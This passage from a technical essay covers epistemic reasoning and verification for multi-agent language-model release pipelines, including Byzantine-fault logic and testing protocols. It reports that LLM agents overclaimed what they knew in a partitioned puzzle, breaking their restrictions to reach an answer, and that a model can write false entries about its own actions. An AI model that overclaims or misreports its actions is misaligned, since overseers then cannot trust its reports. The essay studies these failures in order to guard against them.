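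A fixed rule, which ordinary code can enforce, worked as well as three rounds of discussion. Bollig and colleagues' agent programs go further because they can't deadlock, no matter what the models return.

Agents can also succeed by claiming more than they know. Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir, in *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, divided the clues of a logic puzzle among three agents, with a language model as orchestrator. When the agents were language models with plain instructions, the team solved the puzzle, but about 11% of the checked steps broke the agents' restrictions, for instance by ruling out an answer that the agent's own clues left open. When the agents were symbolic programs that inferred only what their clues supported, every step was valid, but the team got stuck after five rounds of progress. The result comes from one puzzle, and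 the researchers later solved it with the symbolic agents by adding checks on the orchestrator's plans. Still, judged only by the answer, the first team would have scored higher even though its agents broke their restrictions. Similarly, if a release pipeline is judged only by its results, an agent that guesses that H has approved can't be told apart from one that knows, until a guess is wrong.

There is less direct evidence on whether agents track each other's knowledge. In *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) have each agent predict how the others would rate a plan, and favour plans whose ratings stay high across agents with different information. Together with a memory of past misjudgements, this raised success by an average of 9.75% on six benchmarks. But an agent makes its prediction by combining the other agent's job description with its own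 memory. It therefore predicts what it would think in the other's role, and can't discover that the other has missed a message. A receipt is a more reliable way for O to tell whether P has heard of a revocation.

### When an agent may be wrong about itself

So far P's local state has been accurate, even when P's model used it badly, but a language model can also write false entries into its own record. P's summary might contain "cancellation sent to S at 10:28" even though P never sent it, and P can't discover this by rereading the summary.

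Kuznets, Schmid and their colleagues at TU Wien have built a version of the runs framework for such agents. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* shows that no agent can know of an event, because there is a possible run in which the agent has the same local state but everything in its record is false. They call this the brain-in-a-vat scenario. The result holds even in runs where no agent is faulty. Still, an agent can sometimes detect its own fault by comparing its record with its program. P's client could do something similar by checking the summary against the log of calls it actually made.

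The weaker notion of belief, which assumes that the agent itself is working correctly, makes allowance for this. In symbols it is **B_i φ = K_i(correct_i → φ)**. *Communication Modalities* adds a second notion, hope, for what a message from agent i conveys when i may be faulty:

**Hope_i φ = correct_i → B_i φ.**

When O tells P that H has revoked, P learns only that either O is faulty or H has revoked. Suppose at most f agents are faulty. If f + 1 different agents send P the same message, at least one of them is correct, so the message is true.

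One faulty agent can forge every message that travels through it, so a chain of messages supports hope only if every agent on it was still correct when it sent its message. *Network Abstractions for Characterizing Communication Requirements in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (2023) reports a result by Schlögl and Schmid that f + 1 chains with no agent in common are enough for belief. With f = 1, H could send the revocation to P through O and separately through A. If A's warning also went through O, the second chain would add nothing. The earlier rule about learning from the silence of f + 1 reporters works for reporters that may crash, but not for reporters that may misbehave in other ways.

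The number f is hard to justify for language models. Three agents that run on the same model, or read the same misleading document, can all fail together, so two matching reports from them may be no better evidence than one. Models also fail with some probability, and there is no fixed limit on how many will fail at once. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (2026), which studies agents that may not know they are faulty, points out that knowledge is then unattainable if it means complete certainty, because an error always remains possible. A designer can use degrees of belief instead, as Zamir and Moses do, but then needs measured error rates.

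In practice it helps to decide separately which parts of each agent to trust. If the designer trusts P's client and A but not P's model, a field the client copied from A supports knowledge, while a sentence the model wrote supports at most hope. If a summary is wrong, the client can rebuild P's context from A's records. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024) formalizes this kind of recovery.

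### Proving one part and testing the other

A designer can check the two parts of the pipeline in the following order.

1. **Separate code from model calls.** For each safety requirement, list the steps that ordinary software carries out and the steps that depend on a model's choice.
2. **Prove the software's part.** The proof should allow the models to return anything. A typical result is that once P's client has received a revocation, the notice is in P's context at every later model call, including those after a summary.
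3. **Test the model's response to each notice.** Put the notice where the client will really put it, in contexts as long as the real ones and after summaries written by the real summariser.
4. **Report the two results separately,** with the assumptions of the proof and the exact model, prompt and number of runs in the test.

| Requirement | What to prove | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| P stops work on a revoked build | the client puts the notice in P's context before the next model call | the model stops when the notice is there |
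| P holds back the second release at 11:00 | the client copies the notice into the context after each summary | the model still obeys it late in a long job |
| O reports "stopped" only with a receipt | O has a receipt only if P's client has read the revocation | the model doesn't report without a receipt, unless code sends the report |
| S deploys only with a live approval | the check and the deployment form one step | nothing about a model |

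The experiments above suggest several precautions for the third step. Testers should record when the notice arrived and count separately the runs in which the model had already acted. They should include runs without a revocation, so that a model that refuses everything doesn't pass, and judge the outcome from the sink's log rather than the model's account of what it did. They should also compare each run with a matching one without the notice, since the model may have stopped for some other reason.

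Sonnet had no failures in 36 runs with a notice, but by the method Santos-Grueiro used, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. By the same method, it takes about 380 runs without a failure to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,800 to rule out one above 0.1%. These figures hold only for independent runs on tasks like those in the test.

A report on the release pipeline might then read: "We proved that after the client receives a revocation, P's context contains it at every model call, assuming that the client and A work correctly. In tests with this model and prompt, P stopped in all 400 runs with a revocation and published in 396 of 400 without one." Combining these results into "P stops when H revokes" would hide that a new model could change the second one. Changing the model, prompt or summariser calls for new tests, but the proof holds as long as the software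 and the proof's assumptions stay the same.

How much the measured rate matters depends on the sink. If nothing there checks the approval when the action takes effect, the measured rate is H's only protection.
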